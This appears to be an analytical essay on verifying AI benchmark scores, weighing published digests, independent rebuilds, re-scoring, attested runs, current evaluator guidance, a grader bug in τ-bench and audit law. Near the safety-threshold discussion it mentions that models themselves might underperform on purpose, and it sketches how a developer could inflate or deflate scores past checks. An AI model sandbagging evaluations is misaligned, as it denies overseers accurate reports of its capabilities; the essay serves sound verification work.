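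Outsiders have no trusted copy of a closed model, so they need the provider's cooperation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that a TEE could compute a digest of the weights and inference code during the evaluation and again in deployment. The paper estimated that this was one to four years away and left open whether existing AI chips were secure enough. Matching digests would show that customers receive the evaluated model, without revealing its weights.

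## What full verification of one reported score would take

In the invented example, a developer reports 64.6% on a 500-task benchmark and names commit `9f3c2ab`, although the code at that commit would have given 62.0%. Full verification requires evidence for all four links between the source code and the score. It makes sense to start from the score, because the last link takes the least work to check and a failure there can make the other checks unnecessary.

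### From the published number back to the source

To support the claim that the reported score follows from the raw outputs, the developer publishes a verdict for every task and the rule for calculating the total. Any reader can then add up the verdicts, get 62.0%, and immediately see that the reported score is wrong.

A lenient grader would be harder to detect. Suppose the program that ran had passed 13 wrong solutions and counted timeouts as failures. The list would then contain 323 passes out of 500, and 64.6% would be the correct total for that list. To detect the fault, an outsider would need to regrade the saved outputs with a grader built from the public commit. That grader would fail the 13 wrong solutions.

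The outputs also have to be complete and come from one run. A digest that the developer logged when the run ended shows only that nobody has changed them since. An outside model provider's records can confirm more, but there are no such outside records when a developer tests its own model on its own servers.

Evidence that a particular artifact ran is the hardest to get. A digest in the developer's own log is only as trustworthy as the developer, so a sceptical reader needs a trusted execution environment (TEE) to sign the image's measurement, the settings and the outputs.

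A practical way to verify that the artifact was built from the stated source is to have someone independent rebuild the harness's own package, and to accept signed build records for the parts that rarely rebuild to identical bytes. The model's identity needs separate evidence.

With all this evidence in place, the developer would have contradicted it by publishing 64.6%. The TEE would have signed the outputs of the rebuilt image, and the rebuilt grader would have given 62.0%.

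### The evidence in order of strength

SLSA's levels rank evidence about builds but don't cover the evaluation run. The longer scale below is a proposal based on judgement, not an established standard. Each row assumes that the developer has also supplied the evidence in the rows above it.

| Evidence | Link it supports | Who supplies it | Who can check it | False claims that still pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
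| Named version | None, though it tells readers which source to inspect | Developer | Anyone can confirm that the version exists | Almost any, including all the routes to 64.6% |
| Published digests and logs | Outputs to number | Developer | Anyone who can add up 500 verdicts | A log that the developer edited; an image from a private branch |
| Signed build record | Source to artifact | Build service | Anyone with the artifact and the service's public key | A clean image that never ran; a build that used a poisoned cache |
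| Independent rebuild | Source to artifact | Developer supplies the inputs, a stranger builds | Anyone willing to repeat the build | A clean image that never ran; a fault in a compiler that both builders used |
| Re-scoring by an outsider | Outputs to number, and the grader's part in the run | Developer supplies all the outputs, an outsider grades them | Anyone with the outputs and the rebuilt grader | Replaced outputs; a longer time limit than the stated one |
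| Attested run of a rebuilt artifact | Artifact to run, and run to outputs | The TEE's hardware | Anyone with the manufacturer's certificates and the expected measurement | Unreported runs; a bug in the public source; an attack on the hardware |

The rows differ in how hard it is for a developer to cheat. Up to the fourth row, the developer can publish one image and run another. Re-scoring forces the developer to find outputs that pass a sound grader. With an attested run, the developer must either break the hardware or run the benchmark many times and hide the bad results.

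The rows are ordered by strength, but the work is best done in a different order. Re-scoring is in the fifth row, but it takes minutes for most benchmarks and would expose both the timeout rule and the lenient grader even without any signatures. A developer with one spare day should therefore publish the outputs and per-task verdicts before improving the build system.

The last row is also the least tested for agents. The Attestable Audits prototype ran question-and-answer benchmarks on a small model inside an enclave. A software-engineering benchmark also needs a container for each task. If the harness calls a hosted model, that model runs outside the enclave, so the attestation covers the harness and the text it received, but not how the model produced that text.

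### What evaluators record at present

Ordinary good practice, such as Epoch AI's use of version numbers for its SWE-bench Verified set-up, covers the first row and part of the second. The most detailed official advice is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the UK, the US and the European Union, wrote it for third-party evaluators. It is the network's first guidance document of this kind, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

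Under the guidance, evaluators should label each version of an evaluation and keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs, including those of any judge model. They should also record the model version, provider, commit hash and settings, and tag each log to distinguish debugging runs from final ones. The tags could help reveal unreported runs, since an auditor with all the logs could count the runs the evaluator had labelled final.

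Neither a version label nor a commit hash would reveal an uncommitted edit, so the international network overstates its case when it says consistent version labels ensure that people can always trace a result to the exact version of the evaluation behind it. The records it recommends do not include a digest of the artifact, a signed build record or a rebuild. The network's guidance calls for evaluators to retain their logs, which does not make them public, and it leaves agent evaluations mostly to other documents.

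The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started a testing programme called AITE in July. NIST (2026) says its public results will specify the dataset, task, model name, metric, scores and their uncertainty, but it does not list the version of the scoring software. NIST runs the tests itself and has no product to sell, so it is unlikely to deliberately substitute different software, but a reader could not tell whether two scores from different months came from the same grader.

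### An outside evaluator's own measurement

An independent evaluator's score is a check on the model's ability, but it does little to verify which build of the harness produced the developer's score, though people often treat it as a check on that score.

Suppose an evaluator tests the same model with its own harness and gets 62.0%, 2.6 points below the reported score. The developer may have used an altered build, but the evaluator's prompt, tools or token limits could also explain the gap, since changing the harness alone can move a score by much more. If the evaluator gets 64.6%, the altered timeout rule could still explain the developer's score, because the evaluator's harness could suit the model a little better. Neither result is much evidence about commit `9f3c2ab`, because the evaluator never ran it.

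The recommended way of preparing an evaluation weakens the comparison further. The international network suggests, as a rule of thumb, using 70% to 80% of a benchmark's items to tune prompts and settings and keeping 20% to 30% for the reported result. This is a sensible guard against overfitting, but it leaves only 100 to 150 tasks of a 500-task benchmark for the reported result. With that many tasks, the standard error of a score near 62% is four to five points, well above the 2.6 points in question.

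Under the same guidance, evaluators should compare their early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large discrepancies, because a provider may serve a model in a degraded form, for instance with lower numerical precision. This uses the developer's number as the reference value rather than testing it, so an inflated number could lead an honest evaluator to look for a fault in a sound set-up. The check is also coarse because it uses the small exploratory set. That set might have five items, in which case each item changes the score by 20 points, so the check can expose a badly configured server but not a wrong timeout rule.

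Government testers may have a different system from the one that produced the reported score. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that NIST's AI centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers frequently supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Such versions are useful for testing what a model could do if misused, but their scores can legitimately differ from the developer's.

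For many readers, a new measurement is more useful than verification. Someone choosing a model wants to know how well it works, and a careful new test measures that directly. Verifying the build matters when readers have to rely on the developer's own number because nobody else has the tasks, the model or the time to measure it again.

### Private tasks and proprietary harnesses

Much of the evidence in the table requires the developer to publish something, and there are good reasons not to. Models can learn the answers to public tasks, so Scale AI kept the 600 questions of its chemistry benchmark DualChem private. Its head of policy told FedScoop that a trustworthy test needs data the models have never seen (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). NIST's AITE programme likewise tests models on data that their developers cannot see (MeriTalk, *NIST Launches AI Technology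 Evaluation Program*). A harness can also contain trade secrets, such as the methods that make an agent effective.

Verification requires only that a suitable person can see the material. An auditor under a confidentiality agreement can rebuild a private harness and re-score private outputs. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* made this kind of arrangement law for audits of AI developers. A developer can make auditors review documents on its premises and can restrict their notes and copies, but it must still give them the unredacted versions of what it publishes.

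The developer can also commit to the private tasks and grader by publishing a digest of them, and secure hardware can keep the weights and questions private during the test. According to Edwards, NIST's AI centre has worked with OpenMined, a non-profit, on evaluation methods that keep data confidential.

Under these arrangements, most readers must trust the auditor or the hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses having inspectors watch a developer carry out its evaluations, as an improvement on accepting the developer's report. It warns that it may be hard to give inspectors enough access to be sure they are seeing the right model without creating a security risk. An auditor who sees only what the developer selects could honestly confirm that an image is clean even though that image was never run.

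Confidentiality is therefore a good reason to limit who checks a score, but not to leave it unchecked. It is a weak reason to withhold the grader of a public benchmark. In the invented example, the tasks and a version of the developer's code are already public, so releasing 500 verdicts would reveal almost nothing more.

### Which scores justify the cost

Critics could accept all this and still argue that the money would be better spent on harder tasks or more trials. Third-party evaluators have small budgets, and the international network says that which of its recommendations they should prioritize is an open question. Adding signed builds and attested runs to those recommendations would not help evaluators choose among them.

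A simple calculation shows when a check is worth making. Let *p* be the probability that the score is wrong, *d* the chance that the check would reveal the error, *L* the loss from relying on a wrong score, and *C* the cost of the check. The check pays for itself if

p × d × L > C, or equivalently p > C / (d × L).

Nobody knows *p* for published scores, but the second form gives the smallest *p* that makes the check worthwhile. The table uses invented costs and losses, with *d* fixed at 0.8.

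| Check and use of the score | Cost of the check | Loss if the score is wrong | Worthwhile if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-scoring, for a company choosing a supplier | $500 | $50,000 | 1.25% |
| Attested run, for the same company | $200,000 | $50,000 | Never |
| Attested run, for a decision to release a dangerous model | $200,000 | $100 million | 0.25% |

Steps such as digests and re-scoring require few resources, so they are easy to justify for almost any score that people will rely on. Attested inference cost far more than ordinary GPU inference in the Attestable Audits prototype, so only scores with serious consequences warrant it, such as one that decides whether a developer may release a model or must add safeguards first.

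A developer benefits from a high score when advertising a coding model, but may benefit from a low one when testing whether its model can help with cyberattacks. If the company's policy requires extra safeguards above 63%, a score of 62.0% avoids them and 64.6% does not. The developer could lower the score by shortening the time limit or removing a tool. Re-scoring the saved outputs would then confirm the low score, because the model really did fail those tasks.

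Evidence about the program that ran, including its settings, is therefore more important for a safety threshold than for an advertisement. Even an attested run of the agreed harness could understate what a model can do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that developers, or models themselves, might cause a model to underperform on purpose.

### A verified build can grade wrongly

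The score can be meaningless even if every link holds, because the public source may contain a bug. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) gives an example from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent changes a database at the request of a simulated user.

The benchmark's grader compares the database at the end of a session with the one the reference solution would have produced. To produce the second, it resets the database and runs the reference solution. It computes the verdict correctly but never restores the agent's version. τ-bench's own program does not read the database again, so its scores are unaffected. Chen's harness scored each session separately after it had ended, so it graded the reference solution instead of the agent's work.

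Over 4,320 sessions, the harness recorded 4,194 database passes. When Chen replayed the recorded tool calls on a clean database, only 2,883 sessions passed, and the overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The error had added between 24 and 34 points to each agent's score, and correcting it changed which agent came first.

The fault was in how two pieces of software worked together, so build evidence would not have prevented it. A stranger could have rebuilt the harness byte for byte, and a TEE could have signed the 94.3%. A digest of the τ-bench package alone would have been especially misleading, because that package gives correct verdicts in its own runner. Errors in the tasks cause similar problems, as they did in Terminal-Bench.

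Readers may well mistake a "verified" score for a correct one. Anyone with a small budget should probably test the grader before paying for attestation. Chen proposes eight checks for this, some of them very simple. For example, an agent that does nothing must fail, the reference solution must pass, and running the grader must not change what it grades. When Chen inserted seven kinds of defect into graders, the checks found every kind and 54 of the 57 combinations of defect and grader that the study counted as distinguishable from correct behaviour. The method did not transfer to a second benchmark with a different design.

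Build evidence is still useful despite this objection, because a bug is much easier to deal with when people know which build had it. If ten published scores name a harness and the bug exists only in some builds, readers can identify which scores to distrust only from the digests in the run records. Good records also make repairs possible. Chen could correct 4,320 verdicts without querying a model again because the harness had saved every tool call, and others can repeat the analysis offline with the published package.

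Where records are incomplete, an auditor can at least calculate how much of a score they support. Chen describes a method by Gao and Zhou that sorts completed runs into those whose saved evidence shows a pass, those whose evidence shows a fail, and those that remain unknown. If *P* runs pass, *U* are unknown and *N* is the total, the true score lies between

P / N and (P + U) / N.

If the developer in the invented example had kept nothing from the 20 timeouts, not even log entries showing that they happened, the true score could be anywhere from 310/500 to 330/500, or 62.0% to 66.0%. That range includes the reported 64.6%, so the false score could not be ruled out. With a log showing the timeouts, the 20 tasks count as failures under the public rule, and the score is exactly 62.0%.

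### What policy asks for

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (November 2024) rates self-reported evaluations as easy to introduce but says they provide very little confidence on their own. It adds that even external evaluations rely almost entirely on trust that developers are not acting as adversaries. The survey assumes that cheating would come from governments with large resources, which is a much harder case than careless record-keeping at a company.

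The survey estimated that hardware proof of a model's identity was one to four years away, which would mean between late 2025 and late 2028. That estimate does not cover proof of which harness build graded the model, although the survey expects both sides to agree on the evaluation code before it runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE). When the survey was written, the secure mode of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, worked with only one GPU, and the largest models need more than one.

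Official guidance is less demanding. In January, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on NIST AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary guidance for developers, users and third-party evaluators on benchmark tests. NIST wrote that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations were only beginning to emerge. The international network's guidance builds on that draft and refers evaluators to it for details about writing evaluation code. The network also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be reproducible. A developer could meet such a requirement by giving an evaluator an altered image that produces the same score every time.

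Illinois goes further by requiring audits. Its law, SB 315, applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. From 2028, each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks without human oversight, and hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complied with that section of the law. The company and its auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the findings.

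The section on frameworks and audits gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, but it does not mention evaluation software, digests or build records. A build record would most clearly be necessary if the developer had promised in its framework to keep such records, because the auditor would then have to check whether it did. The law also requires the framework to describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards. If future guidance recommended signed builds or published digests, auditors would have a better reason to request them.

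The developer's public statements offer a second route. The Illinois General Assembly requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, and bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Both duties are in the section that the auditor checks. An auditor could reasonably argue that judging whether a summary is misleading requires seeing how the developer produced the scores in it. But the ban exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, which might well protect a developer whose engineer forgot to commit an edit.

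These rules would cover the invented 64.6% score only if the developer had used it to assess a catastrophic risk, so they would not cover an ordinary coding score in an advertisement. The developer must keep the unredacted audit report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards, but the section sets no such period for logs, container images or saved outputs. Even if the rules covered a score, the developer could delete the image that produced it before the annual audit, and the auditor would then have nothing to compare with a rebuild.
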